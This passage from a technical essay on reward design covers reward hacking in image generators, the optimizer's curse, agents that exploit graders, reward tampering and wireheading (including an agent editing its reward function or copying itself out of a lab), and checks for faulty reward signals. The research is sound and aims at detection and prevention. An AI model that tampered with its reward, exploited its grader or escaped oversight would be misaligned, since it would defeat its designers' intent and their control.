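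Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, blame this for a form of reward hacking. When they trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on a scoring model called UnifiedReward, the scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. With another scoring model, the images became badly oversaturated after about 160 steps. Their method, Pref-GRPO, has a model compare every pair of images in the group and rewards each image by the share of its comparisons it wins.

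They argue that win rates spread out more than scores, so dividing by the standard deviation no longer inflates small differences. This can't be the whole explanation, because the method also divides the win rates by their own standard deviation. If the comparisons are consistent and have no ties, four images always have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so their advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, however similar the images are. Win rates do prevent one unusual score from dominating the group. If the highest of the four close scores is 0.709 instead of 0.703, its advantage rises from 1.34 to 1.70 under ordinary GRPO but stays at 1.34 with win rates.

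In an additional experiment, Wang, Li and colleagues separated the effect of using win rates from the effect of the comparison model. They converted UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates, so only the form of the reward changed. UniGenBench and GenEval test how well images match their prompts.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
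| Win rates from the same scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from a comparison model | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Using win rates substantially reduced the drift toward dark images, which supports discarding the sizes of the score differences. But the switch to win rates accounted for only 0.70 of the 5.84 points that Pref-GRPO gained over the original scores on UniGenBench. The rest came from replacing the scoring model with one that compares images directly.

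The number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size. Calculating rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3 for groups of 8 images, and 22 instead of 5 for groups of 16. The average win rate within a group is always one half, so the reward can't show whether the images are improving.

### Is win rate the right objective?

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is the only measure of a model that preference data can justify by themselves. They require two things of any such measure:

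- When a model and its opponent each give a single fixed answer, the measure must rise with the probability that people prefer the model's answer.
- When prompts or answers vary, the measure must weight each case by how often it occurs.

Every measure with both properties is provably the average of h(P), where P is the probability of winning a comparison and h is some increasing function. Ordinary win rate uses P itself, and RLHF uses its log-odds. Any other measure must ignore some of the data or add an assumption that the data don't contain. For example, if A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 70 percent of the time, the Bradley-Terry model implies that A beats C about 78 percent of the time, whether or not people choose that way.

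This is a good argument against treating a fitted score as more than a summary of votes. Win rate also suits a developer who wants people to choose the model's answers, or who sees no fair way to compare how strongly different people feel.

But the theorem doesn't determine h, which matters whenever answers vary in quality. Suppose one model always writes answers with an 80 percent chance of winning. Another writes answers with a 99 percent chance nine times out of ten and a 1 percent chance otherwise. The second model has a higher win rate (89 percent) and higher average log-odds, but if h is the logarithm, the first model is better, with an average of −0.22 compared with −0.47. Preference data don't determine which h is right, because that depends on how bad the worst answers are, which is the information a utility would provide.

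The theorem also does not show that a higher win rate makes people better off. An assistant can have a 99 percent win rate against a rival if its answers are slightly better 99 percent of the time and disastrous the rest. Win rate also depends on the opponent, as in the cycle, where A usually beats B but usually loses to C.

Zhang and Ranganath's experiments suggest that the choice of h may matter less in practice than how well training works. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with three choices of h and four penalty weights, on two datasets. No choice of h was consistently best, and using the exact preference probabilities instead of learned ones didn't reliably help. How well a model reduced its training loss predicted its final win rate much better than either of these did. But they judged every model by its win rate, so the results can't show whether a different objective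 would have served people better.

A designer who wants to maximize average utility needs to know how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a score to people's numerical ratings by least squares recovers the mean utility even with hidden context. Choices between gambles could also provide this information, since they determine each person's utility up to scale and zero point, but the designer would still have to decide how to put different people on a common scale. Averaging the ratings gives more weight to people with extreme preferences, which would help the low-income students but could be dangerous in other cases.

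## What happens when a planner maximizes its own value estimates?

Even with an accurate measure of how much people care about each outcome, a planner still has to predict which outcome a plan will lead to. It typically searches through many plans, estimates how well each would go and carries out the one with the highest estimate. An estimate is only evidence of how well a plan would go, and choosing the highest one favors plans whose estimates are too high.

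Suppose all the plans are equally good, and each estimate is either 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. A single estimate is then right on average. But the highest of n estimates is too high unless all n are too low, which has a probability of 1/2ⁿ. On average, it is too high by

(1 − 1/2ⁿ) − 1/2ⁿ = 1 − 2/2ⁿ

This is 0 for one plan, 0.5 for two, 0.75 for three and 0.998 for ten.

If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), they have no upper limit, so the overestimate keeps growing as the planner considers more plans:

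| Number of equally good plans | Average overestimate of the chosen plan, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example in which three alternatives are all worth 0 but the highest estimate averages 0.85. Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* confirms that the disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. The best plan then tends to win on its true value rather than on a lucky error.

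When all the plans are equally good, the curse causes disappointment but not bad choices. It causes bad choices when some estimates are less reliable than others. For example, if a planner compares one plan that it knows is worth 1 with 100 worthless plans whose estimates have a standard deviation of 1, it will almost certainly choose a worthless one.

The optimizer's curse counts as estimation error, not as substitution of the wrong kind of quantity, because perfect estimates would remove it. But it can occur even when every estimate is right on average before the planner chooses.

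### Correcting for the choice

One correction is to move each estimate toward what the planner expected beforehand, and to move unreliable estimates further. Suppose plans of a certain kind have an average value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Plan A has an estimate of 4, with an error of standard deviation 1, and plan B has an estimate of 3, with an error of 0.5. The corrected estimates are

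- A: 4 × 1/(1 + 1²) = 2
- B: 3 × 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 2.4

so the planner should choose B. If its assumptions are right, the corrected estimate of the chosen plan is right on average, however many plans it compares. If they are wrong, the curse returns. For 1,000 plans that are in fact all worth 0, the same correction only halves the overestimate, from 3.24 to 1.62.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for loops that measure several proposed changes to a system and keep the one that looks best. If the loop measures them on fresh data, the winner's gain is overstated on average by

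(1 − h²) × σ × κ

where h² is the share of the variation in measured effects that reflects real differences, σ is the standard deviation of the measured effects, and κ is the figure from the table above. With ten changes, σ = 1 and h² = 0.5, the winner looks 1.54 better than average but is only 0.77 better.

Accepting only changes that look like improvements also creates a bias, even with a single candidate. Suppose a change makes the system worse by 1, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1. The loop accepts the change only if the error exceeds 1, and such errors average 1.53. An accepted change therefore looks like an improvement of 0.53 on average.

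Another correction is to choose a plan with one set of data and evaluate it with another, as *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) does. This gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen plan's value, but it doesn't correct a bad choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026) warns that common corrections reduce the bias but make the estimate noisier.

### Overestimation in Q-learning

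Q-learning repeats this kind of choice at every step of training. It updates the Q-value of an action toward

r + γ × (highest Q-value in the next state)

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) explains that Q-learning uses the same estimates to select the next action and to evaluate it, so its updates favor overestimates. The error then spreads to earlier states.

For example, suppose Door has ten equally good ways through to Goal, each with a true Q-value of 10, and the agent's estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages 11.54. With γ = 0.9, the agent then learns a Q-value of about 10.4 for going forward from Start, although the true value is 9.

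Double Q-learning trains two sets of estimates on different experiences. It uses one set to pick the action and the other to evaluate it. If their errors are independent, the evaluation at Door averages 10. When the actions differ in value, the evaluation can be too low, because the first set sometimes leads the algorithm to pick a worse action.

*Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes that Double DQN, a widely used neural-network version, only partly removes the bias. Its second network is an older copy of the first, so the two share many errors.

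### Agents that seek high evaluations

These corrections help a planner that uses its estimates to find a good outcome. A planner whose goal is a high estimate has no reason to make them, and should choose plan A because 4 is more than 3.

The AI researcher Alex Turner argues in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* against building agents whose goal is to maximize value estimates. Suppose designers want a system to make diamonds. They build a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce and train an agent to find plans with high grades. If the training works perfectly, the agent's goal is to find plans with high grades, and a plan that fools the grader meets that goal as well as a plan that makes diamonds.

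The designers must then make the grader reliable for every plan the agent might find. With ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ plans. If the grader wrongly gives a high score to one in a billion, a search through 100 random plans has a 1 in 10 million chance of finding such a plan, while an exhaustive search would find 100 billion of them.

Turner's alternative is an agent that values diamonds themselves. *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* argues that such an agent's values guide its search, including which plans it considers next. A plan that fooled the agent's judgment would leave it with fewer diamonds, so the agent has a reason to avoid such plans. Its values therefore don't have to give the right answer for every possible plan.

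One critic objected that powerful AI systems will need the benefits of planning. Turner replied that the problem is only making the grade the goal, not planning itself, so the two disagree less on this point than they first seemed to.

Another objection is that training could give the agent a slightly wrong value. For example, people might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the agent for making them. The agent could then fill the world with pictures without fooling its own judgment. Its designers would call this an exploit, but the agent might consider it a clever idea. Turner expects errors in an agent's values to do less harm than errors in a grader. The critics doubt this, because a capable agent will pursue a wrong value just as effectively as a right one. This is a factual disagreement, but both sides rely on thought experiments, which can't show how large either kind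 of error would be in practice.

### Do trained agents seek reward?

An agent could also treat its reward as the goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably rather get reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting reward. Turner claims that trained agents probably won't become reward optimizers, and that reward is not a kind of utility function.

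The second claim is that a reward changes the agent's network during training so that it becomes more likely to act the same way in similar situations, whereas a utility function ranks outcomes. If a robot gets a reward for putting trash in a can, training strengthens whatever computations led it to do so, and those were probably about trash. The robot may later learn that pressing a certain button also produces reward, but that knowledge alone gives it no reason to press the button.

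A reward can only have this effect if the agent receives it. Suppose pressing a button gives a reward of 1,000, but the initial policy presses it in one of every billion episodes. Over a million episodes, there is about a 0.1 percent chance that the policy ever presses it, so the reward almost certainly has no effect. A utility function with the same numbers would rank pressing the button first, however rarely the policy pressed it. Turner adds that the theorems guaranteeing a reward-maximizing policy require far more exploration than a real agent could survive.

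Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not make them care about reward above all else, just as evolution selected for reproduction without making people care about it above all else. Training also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the goal.

Turner later added a note that the essay addresses policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, such as PPO. The essay therefore applies less directly to agents that search through plans.

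Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that training may well produce reward-seeking. If a system understands the world well, it will tend to earn more by choosing actions it expects to lead to reward than by trying to complete the task. Suppose both approaches earn a reward of 1 in 99 percent of training cases, and in the rest the reward-seeker still earns 1 while the other earns nothing. The averages are then 1 and 0.99, so training slightly but steadily favors reward-seeking.

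Lukas Finnveden argued that such cases are common when people provide the reward, because a model can almost always earn slightly more reward by predicting which action they will rate highest. Steven Byrnes, who studies AI designs resembling the human brain, replied that this small advantage might not determine which policy the model learns, because other features of training can favor a different one. An agent that already has the goal of completing the task may also avoid experiences that would change that goal.

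Others disputed how new Turner's point was. Richard Ngo had already made a similar argument and thought Turner stated it far too strongly. A co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper about trained models with goals of their own, said the paper already contained the basic idea. He saw no practical difference between calling reward an objective that works only through reinforcement and saying it isn't an objective. Both descriptions imply the same changes to the network, so that dispute is about wording. Turner still thinks calling reward an objective misleads people.

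A comment on *AGI will have learnt utility functions* distinguishes reward and value, which both guide learning, from utility, which encodes certain preferences as numbers.

The padded math solutions don't show what a trained agent does when it can get reward without completing the task. A model may write "ready" many times because training reinforced it, without ever predicting its reward. A model that discovers a new way to get reward and switches to it without practice would be stronger evidence.

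### When learned values and reward come apart

As Byrnes explains in *Reward Function Design*, a planning agent usually compares plans using a learned value function rather than the reward function itself. Training shapes this value function to predict future reward.

The reward function and the learned value function take different inputs. In Byrnes's example, evolution can build a brain that gives a negative reward when a large spider is in view, but the brain has no direct way to detect that one is probably hiding nearby. A learned value function can evaluate the thought that a spider is nearby, or a plan that nobody has tried. Because it forecasts future reward, its output can differ from the current reward without being wrong.

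A planner's value estimates are least reliable in situations unlike those in training, and an inventive planner produces plans for such situations. If the agent carries out a bad plan, the reward that follows can correct its value estimates. Byrnes points out that this correction comes too late if the plan was to copy itself out of the lab or edit its reward function.

Many people avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted. In Byrnes's terms, taking the drug would score well on the brain's reward function but scores badly on the learned value function, which determines what the person does. Some people with alcoholism even take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, in effect editing their own reward function. This is good for the person, but an AI system that did something similar would worry its designer.

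This example supports Turner's view that a learner need not pursue its reward. But Byrnes also expects continued training to fit an agent's desires to the reward function so closely that the agent exploits the function's mistakes. Stopping training early would reduce this risk but leave the agent with desires that depend on the order of its experiences, and Byrnes knows of no elegant solution.

### Treating reward as evidence

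A designer can instead build an agent that treats reward as evidence about its goal. Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) proposed an agent that is uncertain which utility function is right. According to *Value learners & wireheading*, the agent considers each possible future, updates its beliefs about the utility function using what it would observe there, and picks the action with the highest expected utility under those beliefs.

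This allows manipulation, because an agent's actions can influence which utility function the evidence supports. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) identifies conditions under which this is a problem for some kinds of agents and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, show that an agent that learns its utility function from reward in the obvious way still has an incentive to tamper with its reward sensor. Suppose the agent reaches state s and observes reward r. It rules out every utility function that doesn't assign r to s, so its expected utility is always r. Maximizing expected utility is then the same as maximizing expected reward, which the agent can increase by tampering with the sensor. Perfect predictions would make the tampering more reliable, so the fault lies in maximizing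 evidence of success instead of success itself.

Their example is a chess program that can reach a neutral position or lose. It assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function in which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one in which losing is worth +1. The neutral position is worth 0 in both. If the program loses on purpose and makes its sensor always report 1, the evidence fits only the second function. The expected utility of this plan is then 1, so the program prefers it to the neutral position.

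Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to allow an action only if the probability the agent assigns to observing each reward matches the probability implied by its current beliefs about the utility function. If the program tampers, it expects a reward of 1 with certainty, but its beliefs give that reward a probability of only 1/3, so tampering is forbidden. Losing without tampering is allowed, but its expected utility is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the program chooses the neutral position. It can still learn, because the reward it actually observes can change its beliefs.

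In a toy experiment with 20 states, an ordinary reward maximizer always chose a state where the sensor reported the maximum reward. Under most settings, the constrained agent's rule allowed only states with a working sensor.

The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. The designer must also supply a set of possible utility functions and beliefs that match the agent's reward predictions wherever the sensor works. Everitt and Hutter leave open how well the method works if the match is only approximate. The rule removes the incentive to tamper, but it doesn't prevent every fault. In the neutral position, a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test because the reward would be 0 anyway.

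In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) compare designs for agents that could change their own reward function. In their example, the agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its initial reward function mistakenly favors rocks. The agent can get the function corrected by visiting a user, or it can alter the function directly.

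| What the agent maximizes | What it does | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | Changes the function to reward both, then collects rocks and diamonds | Tampers with its reward |
| Reward under its current function, planning for later changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks | Protects the original mistake |
| Reward under its current function, ignoring later changes | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds | Doesn't prepare for corrections or guard against accidental changes |
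| The intended reward, inferred from the user's information | Visits the user early, then collects diamonds | Relies on the right assumptions about that information |
| Reward under the function that a fixed safe policy would have led to | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds | May ignore a real correction that the safe policy would not have led to |

The last three designs remove the incentive to tamper only under certain assumptions. One is that the reward function, or the information from the user, affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if, for example, the agent can win others' cooperation by letting them see that it has changed its goals.

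The designs that learn from the user or predict the correction can also give the agent an incentive to gather more information. This is often useful, but Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user. An agent that infers the intended reward never observes that reward, so it can't learn from data how the user's statements relate to it. The designer has to specify that relationship, and a mistake in it could lead the agent to dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

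## Which checks would catch a wrong substitution?

A designer can catch many wrong substitutions before training anything, because the mistake follows from what the score measures and how the optimizer uses it. The simplest checks need only pen and paper. Others need some example episodes, and the most demanding need a training run.

### On paper

The designer writes down what the score estimates, given the training loss and labels, what operation the optimizer applies to it, and what the result would mean if every score were exact. For example, if a process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, adding up its scores gives the expected number of correct steps. The designer doesn't want to maximize that number, and can find this fault without running any code.

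The designer should write down which policy a value depends on and what the agent receives after an episode ends, since both details are easy to leave out. If the agent receives nothing after the end, the sign of the score affects whether it gains by ending early.

This check fails if the labels don't mean what the designer thinks. The comparison loss has the same formula whether people judge rewards or advantages, so only evidence about their judgments can show which one the score estimates.

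The designer can also take two outcomes that people agree how to rank and check that the reward ranks them the same way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) includes this among eight sanity checks for reward functions, which it applies to 19 publications. Knox considers it the most powerful way to find a misaligned reward. Suppose a car gets 1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a crash. A drive that crashes after four stretches totals 3 and a parked car totals 0, so the crash scores higher. Of nine published driving rewards that allowed this comparison, seven also scored the crash higher.

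A related check tests the sizes of the returns as well as their order. With returns of 10 for completing a trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing, driving and parking have the same expected return if the car crashes on one trip in six, because five completed trips offset one crash. If trips are 10 kilometers long and crashes happen halfway, this rate equals one collision every 55 kilometers. Knox compares such figures with the records of US drivers, including drunk drivers aged 16 and 17.

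### Before training

The next checks need the score, the optimizer's rule for combining scores, and some recorded or invented episodes. Three of them change something and look for a change in the best plan:

- **Add a constant.** Add k to the score at every step and see whether a longer or shorter episode becomes the best one.
- **Apply an increasing function.** Replace each score with, for example, its square root or logarithm, and see whether the order of the plans changes.
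- **Vary the discount factor.** See whether the best plan depends on it. With a true reward, it often does. With an exact advantage, it never does. With Q-values used as rewards, the agent acts well at γ = 0 and worse as γ rises.

If changing a feature of the learned score, such as by adding a constant, changes the best plan, the result is worrying only if the training data don't determine that feature. Equal-length comparisons, for example, don't determine the constant. Adding a constant to a true reward can also change behavior, but a true reward's zero point has a meaning.

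Other checks test for behavior that the score should not reward. As in Gao and colleagues' edited solutions, the designer can append an empty step or repeat an old one and see whether the total rises. The designer should also delete useful steps or end the solution early, because negative scores can reward quitting. The test must combine scores exactly as the optimizer does, since padding that raises a sum may leave a minimum unchanged.

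The designer can also search for loops whose scores add up to a positive total. In a small environment, a standard shortest-path algorithm can find them. In Knox and colleagues' grid worlds, the sign of a loop's total predicted most of the differences between methods. A language model never returns to exactly the same state, because its text keeps growing, so the closest equivalent to a loop is a repeated passage.

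Finally, the designer can compare finishing now with finishing later. This needs only two episodes that differ in when they end.

### Three checks on the Start, Door and Goal example

The table shows the results of three checks on five scores, each used as a reward with γ = 0.9. The second and third columns compare finishing immediately from Door with staying there for one move first. The fourth gives the highest undiscounted total of any loop that repeats no state before returning to its start. The last two give the true return from Start for a one-step picker and for an agent that maximizes the discounted sum of scores.

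| Score | Finish now | Finish one move later | Best loop | Return, one-step picker | Return, summing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 10 | 9 | 0 | undecided at Start | 9 |
| Q-value | 10 | 18 | 17.1 | 9 | 0 |
| Exact advantage | 0 | −1 | −0.9 | 9 | 9 |
| Advantage plus 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 9 |
| Advantage plus 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.28 | 0.5 | 9 | 0 |

All three checks flag the Q-value and the advantage plus 1.2. Only the loop search flags the advantage plus 1. At γ = 0.9 this is a false alarm, because discounting gives the loop a lower return than finishing.

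The alarm is correct if the agent uses γ = 0.99 with the same scores. From Door, finishing still earns 1, and staying for one move first earns 0.99. But going back to Start and waiting there forever earns −0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 9.0. The timing check misses this because it compares only the first two plans.

### During training

Episode length, the number of steps and the share of episodes that end early are easy to record, and they reveal lingering, padding and quitting. They need to be read alongside the success rate, because quitting can look like efficiency if only the length is checked. When Jena and colleagues' grid worlds had several possible endings, episodes were shorter with the always-negative imitation reward than with the neutral one, but fewer succeeded.

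Fixing the episode length hides these signs. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) had a good reason to remove variable-length episodes, since an episode that ends when a robot falls gives the agent information about the task. The researchers replaced such endings with penalties that the agent had to learn. However, a score learned this way may have the wrong constant, and nobody would notice until they used the score in a task that can end. Knox and colleagues advise researchers who force a fixed length to explain how this biases which policies are best.

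A designer can use *DERAIL*'s pair of small tasks to test separately whether the learning algorithm itself is biased toward ending or prolonging episodes.

Plotting the score against an independent measure of the outcome catches a wider range of faults. If the score rises while the outcome gets worse, something is wrong, but the plot doesn't show whether the fault is a substitution or an estimation error. The outcome measure must not include the score. Knox examined eight driving papers that added shaping rewards. None explicitly separated the shaping rewards from the true reward, and three reported performance as accumulated reward.

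Even a separate measure can be wrong. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested systems in which a language model writes reward code, trains a policy on it and revises the code. On simulated humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's reference reward, and both human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two simple scripts that made the humanoid hop backward or rock in place earned about as much.

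### A comparison run

The designer can also run a one-step picker on the same score and compare the picker's true outcomes with the reinforcement learning agent's. If the picker does better, the score may be a Q-value or an advantage, which the agent should not add up. If the agent does better, the score behaves more like a reward.

For a process reward model, the picker can generate several next steps and keep the one with the highest score. This takes less compute than a full training run, but the comparison is imperfect because the picker may never reach the states that training leads to. A tie also proves little, because the two methods usually tied in Knox and colleagues' grid worlds even though the learned scores generally contained errors.

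Reinforcement learning may also do worse because it failed to learn. Knox found that a reward that works best with one learning setup can be a poor choice with another, so repeating the run with a second algorithm is a useful check. Designers have reason to be careful, because 92 percent of 24 surveyed experts had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

The table summarizes the checks.

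| Check | Detects | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the loss, labels and operation on paper | Probabilities added up, ranks averaged, confidence used as correctness | Labels with an unexpected meaning, estimation errors | Harmless mismatches, such as an exact advantage used as a reward |
| Rank known outcomes | Scores that favor a clearly worse outcome | Behavior that nobody thought to compare | Cases in which people disagree about the order |
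| Add a constant | Comparison scores added up over episodes of varying length | Faults that don't depend on length | True rewards, whose zero point has a meaning |
| Append, repeat or delete steps | Totals that reward padding or quitting | Padding unlike the tested kind | Extra steps that do useful work |
| Search for loops | Values and inflated advantages used as rewards | Rewards for quitting | Loops that discounting makes unprofitable, tasks that should continue |
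| Compare finishing now and later | Rewards for delay | Detours outside the comparison | Tasks in which waiting is right |
| Apply an increasing function | Ranks or log-odds used as utilities | Faults that preserve the order of plans | Probabilities and utilities, whose sizes have a meaning |
| Vary the discount factor | Scores that already include future reward | Faults present at every discount factor tested | Real trade-offs between early and late rewards |
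| Watch length, steps and endings | Lingering, padding and quitting | Faults in episodes of fixed length, failures of normal length | Harder problems that need more steps |
| Plot the score against the outcome | Most faults that the policy has found, including estimation errors | Faults not yet exploited, errors in the outcome measure | Short-term noise |
| Compare with a one-step picker | Q-values and inflated advantages added up | Scores that mislead both methods | Reinforcement learning that failed to learn, true rewards that need no planning |

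### EPIC: comparing rewards without training

When the designer knows the true reward, they can measure the learned score's distance from it directly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes a distance for this called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). EPIC first removes differences due to shaping and rescaling, which change the numbers but not the best policies and would make plain subtraction a poor measure.

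EPIC replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S and S′ are randomly chosen states and A is a randomly chosen action. If someone has added potential-based shaping to R, the extra terms cancel it exactly. EPIC then measures the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of moves:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

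The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

A small distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimizing the learned reward. Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss in true return is at most

16K × (size of the true reward) × distance / (1 − γ)

where K is large if the best policies often make moves that are rare in the sample. The guarantee therefore depends on testing the right moves.

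They showed this with a reward named Mirage, designed to mislead the test. In a maze, Mirage matches the true reward except at a distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. With moves from a random agent, its measured distance from the true reward was only 0.017, lower than for any learned reward in the same experiment. With moves from an expert, it was 0.00005. Yet policies trained on Mirage did as badly as those trained on the worst learned rewards. When random and expert moves were mixed, the agent got around the wall and then left the direct path, and Mirage's distance from the true reward rose to 0.397.

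Training a policy on the learned reward would have exposed Mirage, but that test can pass a wrong reward. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, so the reward passes. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst option. The test can also fail a good reward because the learning algorithm failed to optimize it.

EPIC can miss a wrong constant. Adding k to R changes C(R) by k + γk − k − γk = 0. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) lists shifts, scaling and shaping as changes that EPIC ignores. Ignoring shifts is correct for tasks that never end, the kind Gleave and colleagues assume. But if the test covers only moves before the end of an episode, EPIC gives a distance of 0 between the exact advantage and the advantage plus 1.2, even though the first makes the agent finish and the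 second makes it wait. To detect the difference, the designer has to include the absorbing state in the test, with the reward of 0 that the agent gets there.

EPIC also pairs states at random, so it may compare rewards on moves that cannot happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that learned rewards are inaccurate on such moves because they are so unlike the training data. It proposes a variant, DARD, that uses information about how the environment works.

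### STARC: comparing how rewards rank policies

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that also use the environment's real transitions. One version first calculates

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ is the state that action a leads to and V is the value, under R, of any fixed policy. This removes shaping, and the average removes differences in how a reward is divided among an action's possible next states. The second step divides all the results by their overall size, √(sum of squares), which removes scale. The third measures the ordinary distance between the two lists of numbers, from 0 for identical lists to 2 for opposite ones.

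The Start, Door and Goal example shows what this check catches. The table uses γ = 0.9, a fixed policy that always goes forward, and a reward of 0 after Goal. It shows the results of the first step, and the last row gives the final distance.

| Move | True reward | Q-value used as reward | Advantage plus 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, forward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Start, stay | −0.9 | 6.3 | 0.072 |
| Door, forward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
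| Door, stay | −1 | 8 | 0.08 |
| Door, back | −1.9 | 14.3 | 0.152 |
| Distance from true reward | 0 | 2.00 | 2 |

The exact advantage produces the same column as the true reward, so its distance is 0. The other two scores are at or near the maximum distance from the true reward because they favor the moves it penalizes.

A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Let J₁(π) be a policy's expected return under the true reward. If the learned reward ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

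J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (highest J₁ − lowest J₁) × distance

for some constant U. There is also a matching lower bound, so a small distance is both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. EPIC has no such lower bound and can report a positive distance between rewards that always rank policies identically.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and the loss from optimizing the wrong reward was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance described here. In a simulated robot-arm task, where they had to estimate the STARC distance from samples, the estimates ranked the test rewards in the expected order. But the estimate was about 0.9 for a pair whose true distance is 0, so such estimates are better for ranking rewards than for deciding whether one is close enough.

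### Why a distance of zero can be misleading

Two scores at distance 0 have the same best policies, but one may be far harder to learn from. Suppose someone shapes the true reward with a potential of −100 times the optimal value. Going forward from Start then earns 0, and staying there earns 90. At Door, staying earns 100, going back earns 190 and finishing earns 1,010.

Finishing at once is still best, since it returns 1,010, while staying one more move first returns 100 + 0.9 × 1,010 = 1,009. EPIC and STARC therefore give a distance of 0 from the true reward. But an agent that has not yet found Goal gets more reward by staying at Start than by going forward, so it may never discover that finishing is better.

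Small errors also do more harm. If the learned score for finishing is 1 percent too low, finishing earns 999.9 and staying forever earns 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000, so the agent never finishes. With the original reward, a 1 percent error would not change its behavior.

The same thing happens with an added constant. The advantage plus 1.1 has a STARC distance of 0 from the true reward, but the advantage plus 1.12 has a distance of 2. A designer who gets a distance of 0 should therefore add small errors to the score and measure again.

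### Tests on real reward models

In Gleave and colleagues' maze, EPIC distance predicted which learned rewards would train good policies. Two rewards with distances of 0.036 and 0.069 led to returns of about −5.5, close to the −5.2 from training on the true reward. Two with distances of 0.57 and 0.78 led to returns of −27 and −31. The ranking roughly held in a second maze with the wall moved.

In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) tested CLIP, a general-purpose model that compares images with text. They rewarded a simulated humanoid according to how closely CLIP judged its image to match a description such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". People labeled which states met the goal, and the CLIP reward's EPIC distance from these labels correlated well with how the trained policies performed. But the robot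 was supposed to hold its pose, so staying in a high-scoring state was correct. The experiment therefore could not show whether EPIC would detect the problem when an agent stays in such a state instead of finishing its task.

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes distance measures as particularly suitable when a dataset contains true rewards, but in most applications nobody has a true reward to compare with. Gleave and colleagues suggest that designers without one could compare several learned rewards and put more trust in the larger groups that agree. This could help with estimation errors, but models trained on the same mistaken assumption about human judgments would agree and all be wrong.

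Process reward models have been tested more directly. Before their attacks and training runs, Tiwari and colleagues edited thousands of solutions, or the questions they answered, and measured how the scores changed. A good model's scores should stay the same after harmless edits and fall after harmful ones.

| Edit | Average change, Qwen scorer | Average change, Skywork scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
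| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |

The Qwen scorer looks reliable on these four edits, even though it gave full reward to a single sentence promising to solve the problem. None of the edits in the table tested an answer with no content. If the edits that made solutions wordier lengthen existing steps without adding new ones, as in the paper's example, they would also fail to reveal padding when step scores are summed.

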